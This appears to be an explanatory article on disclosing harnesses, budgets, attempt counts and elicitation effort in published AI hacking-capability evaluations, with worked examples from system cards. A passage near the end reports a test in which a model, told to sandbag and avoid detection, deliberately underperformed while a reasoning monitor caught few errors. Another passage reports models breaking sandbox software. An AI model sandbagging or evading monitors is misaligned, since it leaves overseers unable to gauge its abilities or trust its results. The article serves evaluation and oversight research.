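# Disclosure of Harnesses, Tools and Elicitation Effort in Published AI Cyber Results

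## What stands behind a published cyber score

AI developers, governments and researchers test how well AI models can break into computer systems, and many publish the results. The headline result is usually the percentage of a set of hacking tasks that a language model solved. A language model only produces text, so to hack anything it needs software that turns the text into commands, runs them and passes the output back. This software is the harness, which many authors call a scaffold. It consists of the prompts, the control loop, the memory, the rules for retrying after an error and the interfaces to tools.

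*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model and a harness jointly produce every agent score, and that publishers rarely disclose the harness. The paper is mainly about coding benchmarks, but the point also applies to hacking, where testers also have to choose tools, set a budget, pick a model version and define success. Together, these choices make up the setup.

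### One test run from start to finish

Most cyber tests use either capture-the-flag tasks or cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a contained hacking puzzle in which the solver finds a weakness in a target system and uses it to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step range called The Last Ones, which runs from first reconnaissance of a corporate network to full control of it. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a human would need about 20 hours to finish the range.

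AISI also maintains Inspect, open-source software for running such tests. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes a complete capture-the-flag run in a couple of dozen lines of code, and the run is a convenient example.

Careful testers check that a puzzle works before they test a model on it. With Inspect Cyber, an add-on for hacking tests, they can run a script containing the known solution and score the result with the same steps they will use for the model. According to Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, anything short of a perfect score may mean the task is faulty. Without this check, a broken puzzle would look like a failure of the model.

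In the tutorial's example, the tester next starts an isolated Linux machine (a sandbox) and copies the puzzle's files into it. In a short prompt, the tester tells the model that it is a capture-the-flag player, gives the flag's format, and asks it to explore the system and submit what it finds. The model gets two tools, a Bash shell and Python.

The model then works in a loop. It reads the prompt, reasons about it and asks for a command, such as a listing of the files. The harness runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation, which the model reads before asking for another command. The model sees only what the harness gives it and, as Zhang and colleagues stress, keeps no memory between steps beyond what the harness carries forward. This becomes a problem in a long run, because the conversation outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take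 in at once. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of offensive and defensive security agents, used a harness that condensed the conversation whenever it filled 90% of the window.

The run ends when the model submits the right flag or reaches a limit. The tutorial allows three answers and a conversation of up to 30 messages. Other testers cap time, money or tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the researchers capped spending and did not tell the agents. Whether to tell them is also a choice, since an agent that knows its budget might work differently.

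Finally, a scoring program looks for the flag in the submitted answer, and Inspect saves a log of the run. Scoring a range takes more judgement, because testers can count either the steps completed or only the runs that reach the end.

A single run is weak evidence because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so testers repeat runs and combine the results. The average success rate of a single attempt is called pass@1, and the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts is called pass@k. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 20% and ten attempts, that is about 89%. The same runs can therefore accurately be reported as 20% or 89%, and readers need to know which rule was used to interpret the score. According to Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*,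 a page in a public collection of tests, Google DeepMind's researchers ran each challenge in one set of hacking challenges ten times and counted it as solved if at least one run succeeded.

### Who publishes, and who reads

AI developers run safety tests on their own models and publish the results in a system card, also called a model card or safety report. People inside the company read the results first. At OpenAI, a group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to sufficiently reducing the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and also during development if the model reaches the "Critical" threshold.

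In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI later planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities only to a group of testers at first. Outsiders who read a system card are often, in effect, checking a decision the company has already made.

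Government institutes publish for a wider and more mixed readership. AISI's results inform the UK government about AI risk, and the institute also uses them to advise ordinary organisations on security basics such as updates and access controls. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does comparable work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. NIST also says that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. Some government testing will probably never be made public. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that federal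 agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models.

Contracted testers are outside companies and nonprofits that evaluate models by arrangement with a developer or a government. One of them, Irregular, describes in *FrontierCyber* a test in which models get no hints about where to look and attack real systems that have their normal defences in place. Irregular built the test partly because one-off discoveries of real flaws, though impressive, are hard to reproduce or compare across models. The developer who ordered the work reads it first, but buyers may come to rely on it too. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document for outside evaluators from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is based on the expectation that businesses and governments will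 need such evaluators when they decide how to adopt AI.

Academic and benchmark authors write for other researchers, but people choosing a model from a leaderboard also use their results. Zhang and colleagues argue that people read the same benchmark number in three incompatible ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a fact about the whole agent, meaning the model plus its harness. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. This seems right, but it is a problem for people deciding which models to fund or restrict, who mostly want to know about the model.

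### Two claims that a score can support

A cyber score from a strongest-effort test can support the claim that a model can do at least this much when skilled people try hard to draw out its abilities. A score from a same-settings comparison can support the claim that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) draws much the same distinction and adds a separate claim about how well safeguards resist attack, which concerns the protections around a model more than its hacking skill.

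Zhang and colleagues write B(*M*, *H*) for the score of model *M* under harness *H*. Here *H* stands for everything in the setup except the model. Testers who want a strongest-effort result look for the largest value of B(*M*, *H*) over every *H* that a capable attacker could plausibly put together. They cannot try every *H*, so the best score they find is a lower bound. The bound can fail if the model found a leaked answer or tricked the scoring program, because its real skill may then be lower than its score. For a same-settings comparison, testers run two models under a single fixed *H*. They do not search for a better *H*, so the results do not show how high either model could score.

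This is why the two claims need different details. With a strongest-effort result, the reader has to judge how thoroughly the testers searched for the model's best performance. Elicitation is the work of drawing out that performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, a better harness, or several copies of the model that criticise one another. OpenAI asks publishers of such results for the harness and tools, the guidance on elicitation, the budget and cost, and an argument that the setup is a credible proxy for the capability. The reader also needs to know whose effort the testers were imitating. AISI notes that malicious actors differ widely in skill and in access to computing power, so a setup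 that fits a well-funded state team would overstate what a lone criminal could do.

In a same-settings comparison, equal treatment of the models matters more to the reader than how hard the testers tried. The reader therefore needs to know the shared tasks, scoring method, harness and budget, and any known way in which the harness suits one model better than another. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, runs every model under identical code with no model-specific prompts or retry rules, and anyone can check this in the published source. OpenAI would also accept a fixed set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues would limit either kind of ranking to the harnesses that the testers used.

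A score can mislead when it was produced to compare models but is used to estimate the limit of AI capability, or the reverse. Suppose that an institute runs ten models through a plain harness with a modest budget in order to rank them, and a newspaper then reports the top score as the limit of what AI can do, although the institute never tried to find that limit. Or suppose that a developer spends three weeks tuning a harness for its new model and publishes the result beside an older model's score from a stock harness. Part of the gap between the scores comes from the tuning. OpenAI recommends labelling such a table as a comparison of systems, which is accurate, but readers who skip the label will still take it as a comparison of models.

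### Eight fields for describing a setup

Several organisations have proposed lists of what a publisher should disclose, and the lists partly overlap. Eight fields cover most of what is relevant to a cyber score. The entries below are from a made-up example in which an institute tested a model, Model M, on 40 capture-the-flag tasks.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Harness name and version | Lantern 2.3, our own harness; compacts the conversation at 90% of the context window |
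| Tool list | Bash, Python, a debugger and a disassembler; no vulnerability scanner |
| Internet access | None; the sandbox can reach only the target machine |
| Budget and attempts | 5 million tokens per attempt; 10 attempts per task; 3 flag submissions per attempt |
| Model variant and safeguards | Helpful-only version of the 3 March checkpoint, two weeks older than the released model; content filters off |
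| Scoring rule | Exact flag required; pass@1 of 31% and pass@10 of 58%; we struck out two successes after finding leaked answers |
| Elicitation work done | Two engineers for three weeks; four prompts tried on 12 separate practice tasks; scores still rising at the budget limit |
| Reason given for anything withheld | We withhold the exploit-writing prompt because it could help attackers; government testers may request it |

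The harness's version number matters because commercial harnesses change from release to release. *Claw-Eval* avoids them partly because nobody can reproduce a score once the harness has updated. Even the default settings of a public test may be unstable. The Inspect Evals documentation for *Cybench*, a well-known set of capture-the-flag tasks, gives a default limit of 30 messages per run. *Capture the Flags* (2026) used what it describes as the default settings for the same tasks and reports no message limit. Perhaps the software changed in between, but "we ran Cybench with default settings" is not enough to establish how the test was run. Testers can also deliberately make variants of a task with other prompts or tools, which AISI's *Inspect Cyber* presents as a selling point.

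Internet access has a field separate from the tool list because it changes which tasks are possible and whether a model can look up the answers. Inspect Evals' *InterCode* includes 78 of the benchmark's original 100 challenges because the other 22 need the internet. If a model looks up a published solution, its score reflects searching more than hacking.

"Attempts" is the easiest word in the table to misread. It can mean the wrong flags a model may submit within one run (three by default in Cybench) or entire fresh runs (ten in the Google DeepMind rule). A publisher who reports only "three attempts" leaves the reader to guess which is meant. The token budget for each run also matters. AISI found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens.

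The field for model variant exists because testers often use a model that the public can't. They may get an early checkpoint, which is a saved state from training, or a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If they test the ordinary version, some refusals will look like failures to hack, so OpenAI asks publishers to state how many runs were spoiled by refusals. The International Network wants evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get around them.

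The invented institute reports in the elicitation field that it used 12 separate practice tasks. This matters because testers who tune a prompt on the same tasks they later report will partly fit the prompt to those tasks, and the score will overstate performance on other tasks. The remark that scores were still rising at the budget limit matters more for risk, because it means the 58% is a lower bound.

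Publishers sometimes have good reasons to withhold part of a setup. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno recommends that developers disclose enough for auditing without publishing instructions that would enable misuse or expose intellectual property. The last field records each item withheld and the publisher's reason. If the imaginary institute had left out its exploit-writing prompt without saying so, readers would have assumed that Lantern 2.3 ran with ordinary prompts, and anyone who rebuilt the test from the other seven fields would have got a lower score without knowing why.

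## How unreported settings change the meaning of a score

When a publisher leaves out part of the setup, readers tend to guess at it, often without noticing. The number of attempts is the clearest example of how far off a guess can be, because the error can be calculated.

### Attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is 10%, the chance of twelve straight failures is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so pass@12 is about 72%. A reader who sees only "72%" will probably assume the model succeeds seven times in ten, when it actually fails nine times in ten. This matters a lot if a defender would notice the first failed attack.

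Repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent, because they use the same model, prompt and harness and so tend to fail in the same ways. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding a real flaw in open-source software, writing an input that triggers it and then patching it. Agents that failed a task once mostly failed it again on a second try because they repeated similar mistakes.

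Averaging causes a related error. The formula holds for one task with its own *p*, but publishers usually report an average over many tasks. In AISI's results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI included in the model's system card, the model had a pass@1 of 66.7% and a pass@5 of 90.5% on expert-level tasks, whereas the formula gives a pass@5 of 99.6%. The gap is wider for GPT-5.4, which had a pass@1 of 52.4%. The formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6%, and AISI measured 71.4%. The samples were small, with margins of 13 to 20 points, but averaging should produce a gap in this direction. For example, a model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% however many attempts it gets.

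Nobody can reliably convert a published pass@12 into a pass@1. Arithmetic guarantees only that pass@1 is between one twelfth of pass@12 and pass@12 itself. If pass@12 is 59%, pass@1 could be anywhere from about 5% to 59%.

### OpenAI's pass@12 scores

The 59% score comes from OpenAI's system card for o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools, ran each capture-the-flag task 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one run. On this measure, o3 solved 89% of the high-school tasks, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. OpenAI said these results were likely lower bounds because a better harness or better elicitation could raise them.

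The phrase "the best set of rollouts" is ambiguous. If OpenAI picked the best 12 runs out of 16 for each task, a single success in the 16 would be enough to count the task as solved, and the reported figure would be a pass@16. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would then score 81%, instead of the 72% expected for pass@12.

OpenAI was still using this rule in the GPT-5.5 card a year later, though the model had saturated the tasks. In the same card, OpenAI counts a cyber-range scenario as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it reports pass@1 over three runs because it wanted to measure consistency. A model that succeeds consistently is cheaper to use and may be better at evading defences that look for repeated attempts.

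Each rule is defensible, but under a one-in-16 rule a single run can decide the result for a model that rarely succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario called Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.4 failed it and GPT-5.5 passed it. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at this scenario, or one lucky run may have made the difference, and a reader can't tell which from a pass/fail table.

Comparisons over time are also harder when scores come from different settings. To combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had to use scores at pass@1, pass@8, pass@12 and pass@16. It also had to split OpenAI's capture-the-flag results in two, because OpenAI had run o3 and earlier models on an "original" setup and GPT-5 and later models on a "refactored" one.

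A reader who does not know about the rebuild can easily misread OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports a rise from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. With o3's earlier 59% included, the series runs 59, 27, 76, which suggests that OpenAI's models lost half their hacking skill in four months and then nearly tripled it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI mostly runs only the professional tier. If the 27% comes from that tier, the rebuild is a much likelier explanation for the drop than a real loss of skill. Comparing scores across the rebuild would require an old model's score on the new setup.

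### Cost per success

Readers also need to know what each attempt cost. Let *E* be the expected number of attempts up to the first success. The model always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and is back where it started, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. If each attempt uses a budget *B*, then:

expected cost per success = *B* / *p*

A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt needs 20 attempts per success on average, or 40 million tokens. At 50 million tokens per attempt, the same 5% would mean a billion tokens per success. This calculation somewhat overstates token use when runs end early, so evaluators who have the logs can get a more accurate figure by dividing the total tokens used in all attempts by the number of successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* credits the contractor Irregular with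 proposing this measure.

A higher success rate can come with a higher cost per success. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Dividing the budget by the success rate, a success takes 40 million tokens at the smaller budget and about 167 million at the larger. An attacker who can restart easily might therefore prefer many short runs, provided that short runs can solve the task at all. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. Very small budgets produce almost no successes, while very large ones allow runs to continue long after they have gone irretrievably wrong.

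Runs often cost little. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. At that price, a 5% success rate means $200 per success, which many criminals could afford. For this reason, OpenAI wants reports to consider cost per success alongside the success rate. Irregular did so for GPT-5.5 on CyScenarioBench, its set of long attack tasks. The average success rate rose from GPT-5.4's 9% to 26%, while the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7, roughly what the higher success rate alone would produce.

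### Token budgets and rising curves

AISI's tests on The Last Ones, its 32-step range, are the clearest evidence of how much a low token cap can understate a model's ability. AISI let models spend up to 100 million tokens per run and plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got ten runs at the full budget. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each got 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex got ten. These four models got only five runs each up to 100 million, so the upper part of their curves rests on fewer runs. AISI stopped two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, at 10 million.

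OpenAI, citing AISI's range evaluation, reports that the tenfold increase in budget improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. The 59% is almost certainly a proportional gain, because a gain of 59 percentage points would be 19 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6, the strongest model before Mythos Preview, averaged only 16 steps in total.

The effect is stronger for complete attacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have reported zero complete takeovers for Mythos Preview, which finished the range in three of its ten attempts. Readers unaware of the cap would have concluded that the model couldn't finish the range.

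When evaluators plot success rate against tokens used, they count each attempt as a failure until it succeeds and as a success from then on. The curve therefore can't fall, so the score at one token cap is a lower bound on what the same runs would score at any higher cap. If the curve is still rising at the cap, more tokens would very likely have produced more successes, but nobody knows how many more because nobody tested a higher cap.

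*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's score is still rising at the token cap by comparing it with the score at half the cap. It converts the difference into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and treats anything below one point as levelling off. By this test, all ten models' scores were still rising on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two levelled off, apparently for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

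Readers need scores at several budgets to roughly forecast the score at another. AISI, for example, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its tasks.

Token budgets also affect claims about the pace of progress. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Since newer models make better use of extra tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Two analysts using the same models and tasks but different budgets could therefore disagree about how fast AI hacking is improving without either making a mistake.

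A report that states only the total budget leaves out whether testers used it for one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench, whose command-line work is the closest to hacking, splitting the same total across ten runs raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0%, though Opus 4.6 did worse. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, splitting raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6%.

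### Caps in dollars

Some testers cap spending instead of tokens, but the same dollar limit gives an expensive model fewer tokens than a cheap one. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) follows earlier work in capping each attempt at $3, after which the attempt counts as a failure. The study covers 240 hacking challenges and six leading models, so the same cap applies across very different tasks and prices.

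Shi and colleagues measured how much a spending cap can affect results. They varied the cap while giving each model 90 minutes per task in its developer's harness. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent found a flaw, triggered it and patched it without breaking the software.

| Model | $1 cap | $5 cap | $10 cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.4% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
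| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 10.4% | 10.6% | not run |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4% | 14.5% | 20.7% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7% | 17.4% | 22.6% | not run |

With a $1 limit per task, Opus 4.5 comes last by a wide margin. At $10 it is close behind the leaders, and without a limit it scores higher than any other model in the table did at $10. More than half of its runs hit the $10 limit. The researchers kept that limit for their main comparison to keep conditions equal, but they also published the uncapped score. Someone who saw only the $10 results would reasonably conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was the better hacker, which is true for a buyer with $10 to spend on each task but quite possibly false for a state agency with a larger budget.

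### The harness

Harnesses can change a score as much as budgets do. Some harnesses use compaction, which summarises earlier work to free space in the model's context window. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own cyber ranges with and without compaction, and the model performed better with it. A range takes many steps, and a model that loses track of a password it found 200 commands ago has to find it again or give up. OpenAI concluded that, for some models, testing without compaction will understate their capability. Compaction is a small software feature, so a publisher could easily forget to mention it.

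Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of the harness alone by running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 615 tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenHands, with the same limits of $10 and 90 minutes. When they gave the model the triggering input and asked only for a patch, it succeeded on 77.4% of tasks in Claude Code and 68.9% in OpenHands. When it had to do everything itself, the scores were 10.6% and 5.4%. The gap arose at the hacking stage, where the model triggered a crash in 18.1% of tasks in Claude Code and 9.3% in OpenHands.

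The researchers attribute the gap largely to how the harnesses read code. OpenHands often loads entire files into the model's context, which uses more tokens and money, whereas Claude Code searches for the relevant lines. Claude Code also keeps a running to-do list. Harness differences unrelated to the model's training therefore about doubled its score, but a reader who saw 5.4% under the heading "Sonnet 4.5" would attribute the low score to the model.

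A model may still be able to score higher even when a larger budget barely improves its results. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code gained almost nothing when Shi and colleagues raised its budget cap from $5 to $10. When they restarted the failed tasks with a summary of the previous attempt and an explanation of why it had failed, the total rose from 10.6% to 15.4%. The explanation helped the model, so the comparison isn't entirely clean, but an attacker could automate much of that feedback.

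*When Agents Fail* (2026), which covers agent benchmarks in general, reports that changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of models within one benchmark. Some testers therefore try several harnesses and keep the best result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports "best-harness success rates" on the company's FrontierCyber test, meaning the rate of whichever harness did best. This is a sensible choice for a strongest-effort result, and Irregular labels it. Without the label, readers would assume the rate came from an ordinary harness and might compare it with another firm's single-harness score. Picking the best of several noisy results also favours lucky ones, so it helps to know how many harnesses the testers tried.

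### Hints, feedback and the version tested

Testers can also help the model in ways that a score does not show. OpenAI ran o3 on two cyber-range scenarios under three conditions: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan of attack, and with part of the code needed to solve the scenario. The model solved neither scenario in the first two conditions and solved both, fairly reliably, in the third. A report that o3 can complete a simulated network attack would be accurate but very misleading if it left out the code o3 was given.

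A less obvious way to help a model is to tell it whether its answer is right. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests outside cybersecurity, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition the models learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other they learned only that the software had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. For AISI's hacking tasks, the researchers have data only with feedback. Feedback is less artificial than it sounds, because a real attacker usually finds out whether a break-in worked. Still, a model that may keep guessing until the scorer accepts an answer is taking an easier test than a model with one submission, and readers need to know which test was used.

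Even the model's name can be too vague to show which checkpoint was tested. AISI reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the checkpoint it had tested before.

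## What AI developers' system cards reveal

System cards are the obvious place to look for these missing settings. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long cards with a cyber section. These include OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. They don't show how Google, Meta or the Chinese laboratories report their tests.

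System cards also go out of date quickly. The Mythos 5.1 card records Anthropic's practice as of September, and on 9 November Anthropic announced the next versions in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), their card again has a cyber section.

### OpenAI's expert-led test of Astra

OpenAI's main cyber claim about Astra is that it reaches the Critical level of the company's Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to do something the attacker has no permission to do. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a goal.

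To test this, OpenAI ran six automated benchmarks, hired Irregular to run others, and had its own security experts run Astra on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI describes the expert-led test most fully. The experts used the standard Codex harness, the software behind OpenAI's coding agent, with reasoning effort set to Ultra. They gave Astra web access, up to 64 subagents (further instances of the model that it can hand work to), and the source code and builds of each target. Astra also had common research tools such as debuggers, which pause a running program for inspection, and disassemblers, which turn machine code back into readable instructions. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them contribute ideas or steer the research.

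Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also targeted the kernel, or core, of an operating system, and within 12 hours it had an exploit that gave a user of the machine more privileges than the system allowed.

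This is far more informative than a percentage, but OpenAI does not state how many times it ran each target. "Within 12 hours" could describe a success on the only try or on the twentieth. OpenAI also writes that the targets included a browser and a kernel, so there may have been others that Astra failed to break.

The hours are also hard to interpret. The 41-hour browser attack would have taken 41 agent-hours if one agent worked alone, or about 2,600 if 64 subagents worked in parallel throughout. OpenAI gives no token count or cost for the test, so readers cannot tell whether a criminal group could afford to repeat it.

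These gaps weaken the Critical claim less than they might seem to, because OpenAI claims that the model *can* do something, and one properly verified success is enough to support that. Poor elicitation could only have made the model look less capable than it is. The claim is weakest on the word "many" in the definition of Critical, because readers would need to know how many targets Astra faced and how strong their defences were to judge it. OpenAI withholds the product names, detailed configurations and workings of the exploits because some systems may still be unpatched.

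Irregular's results, which OpenAI summarises in the same card, make the missing configurations more of a problem. Both the card and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* report that Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts describe a hardened kernel being compromised within 12 hours.

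Perhaps Irregular applies a stricter standard of "fully hardened", or perhaps the results differ because Irregular's tests ran without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts allowed the web and 64 subagents. To choose between these explanations, a reader would need the target configurations and Irregular's harness and budget. OpenAI has a decent reason to withhold the configurations, but it gives no reason for leaving the harness and budget out of the card.

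### What Astra's 100% on ExploitBench means

ExploitBench is a set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets the flawed source code, the patch that fixed it, a short description and the usual development tools, and it has to turn the flaw into an attack. The benchmark's software checks for 16 signs of progress, which range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any code.

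OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw and credited it with every sign of progress from any of them, so one full exploit earned full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100% under this rule.

Five attempts at each of 41 flaws make 205 attempts. Under this rule, a score of 100% requires at least one full exploit per flaw, or 41 in total, so anywhere from 20% to 100% of the attempts could have ended in a full exploit. The real rate is probably well above the minimum, because Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

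OpenAI also warns that the score may be inflated because Astra might have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different V8 flaw from memory and used it to reach arbitrary code execution. This counted as a success under the scoring rule, which is fair as a test of whether the model can break this build of V8 but much less so as a test of whether it can work out an exploit from a patch.

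To get around the problem, OpenAI built an internal version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. The company reports that Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found and exploited two zero-days during the evaluation.

### Astra's other benchmarks

OpenAI's disclosure is less consistent for the other tests. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, each of which gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The model has to turn these into an exploit that runs code on a remote machine and retrieves a flag. OpenAI set no time limit but capped the number of tokens, and its description does not give the cap. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4%, which is about 368 challenges. Readers cannot tell from the score whether Astra failed the other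 500 or so because it reached the token cap or because it could not build a working exploit.

OpenAI explains its restrictions on the ExploitGym environment. It used a version of the benchmark that stays offline and blocks the installation of new software, partly to stop the model from cheating and partly to make a sandbox escape less likely. These precautions are sensible, but a real attacker can install any software that helps, so the score is more useful for comparing models than for estimating what Astra could do in the hands of a well-equipped attacker.

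SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. It contains 262 compiled programs derived from 19 private projects, and a model must meet six objectives to solve each one. OpenAI reports that Astra had a pass@4 of 99.2%, against 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while using about a quarter as many output tokens. OpenAI correctly counts the tokens from all four attempts, but its definition of pass@4 is less clear. It took the highest accuracy "achieved by any of the trials", which could mean that it counted a program as solved if any attempt solved it, or that it ran the whole benchmark four times and kept the best run. The second method would usually give a lower score.

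In Sandbox Bench, an internal test, Astra broke ten of 22 pieces of software similar to those OpenAI uses to contain its own models, and Sol broke one. OpenAI withholds the names of the software because all but one of the flaws are zero-days. OpenAI also omits the budget and the number of attempts, without giving a reason. This omission is harder to excuse than the missing names, because knowing how many attempts each target got would not enable an attack.

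### Which version of Astra took the tests

OpenAI does not say in its description of the cyber benchmarks which variant of Astra it tested. It could have been the released model with its refusal training, a helpful-only model or an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI is more careful in the biology section of the card, where it reports scores for both a helpful-only model and the ordinary one in several tests, and counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound.

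Counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score on a test of practical laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse some cyber requests and to resist attempts to talk it out of refusing. If refusals lowered its scores on ExploitGym or Sandbox Bench, the published results understate what the model can do for anyone who gets around its safeguards. Refusals did not lower its ExploitBench score, which was perfect.

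OpenAI notes that its figures for previously launched models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may therefore differ slightly from the version customers first received, and a reader comparing the Astra and Sol cards could mistake the effect of an update for measurement noise.

OpenAI writes that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the results are a lower bound. This passage covers biology, cybersecurity and AI research together. In this passage, OpenAI does not say which methods it tried on which cyber test, or how much any of them helped.

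The card's tests of whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, are a further reason to read the scores as a lower bound. When OpenAI instructed it to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they are not evidence that it held back on the cyber tests. But a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can sandbag undetected.

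### Anthropic's ExploitBench setup

Anthropic ran the same 41 V8 flaws on Claude Opus 5 and described its setup more fully than OpenAI did. It used the benchmark's own harness, allowed up to 300 turns per run and ran five trials per flaw in each of two conditions. It raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12 so that slow, careful reasoning would not exhaust it before the model had used its turns, and it stopped any single tool call after 30 minutes. Anthropic says it did not use a custom harness "designed to improve scores".

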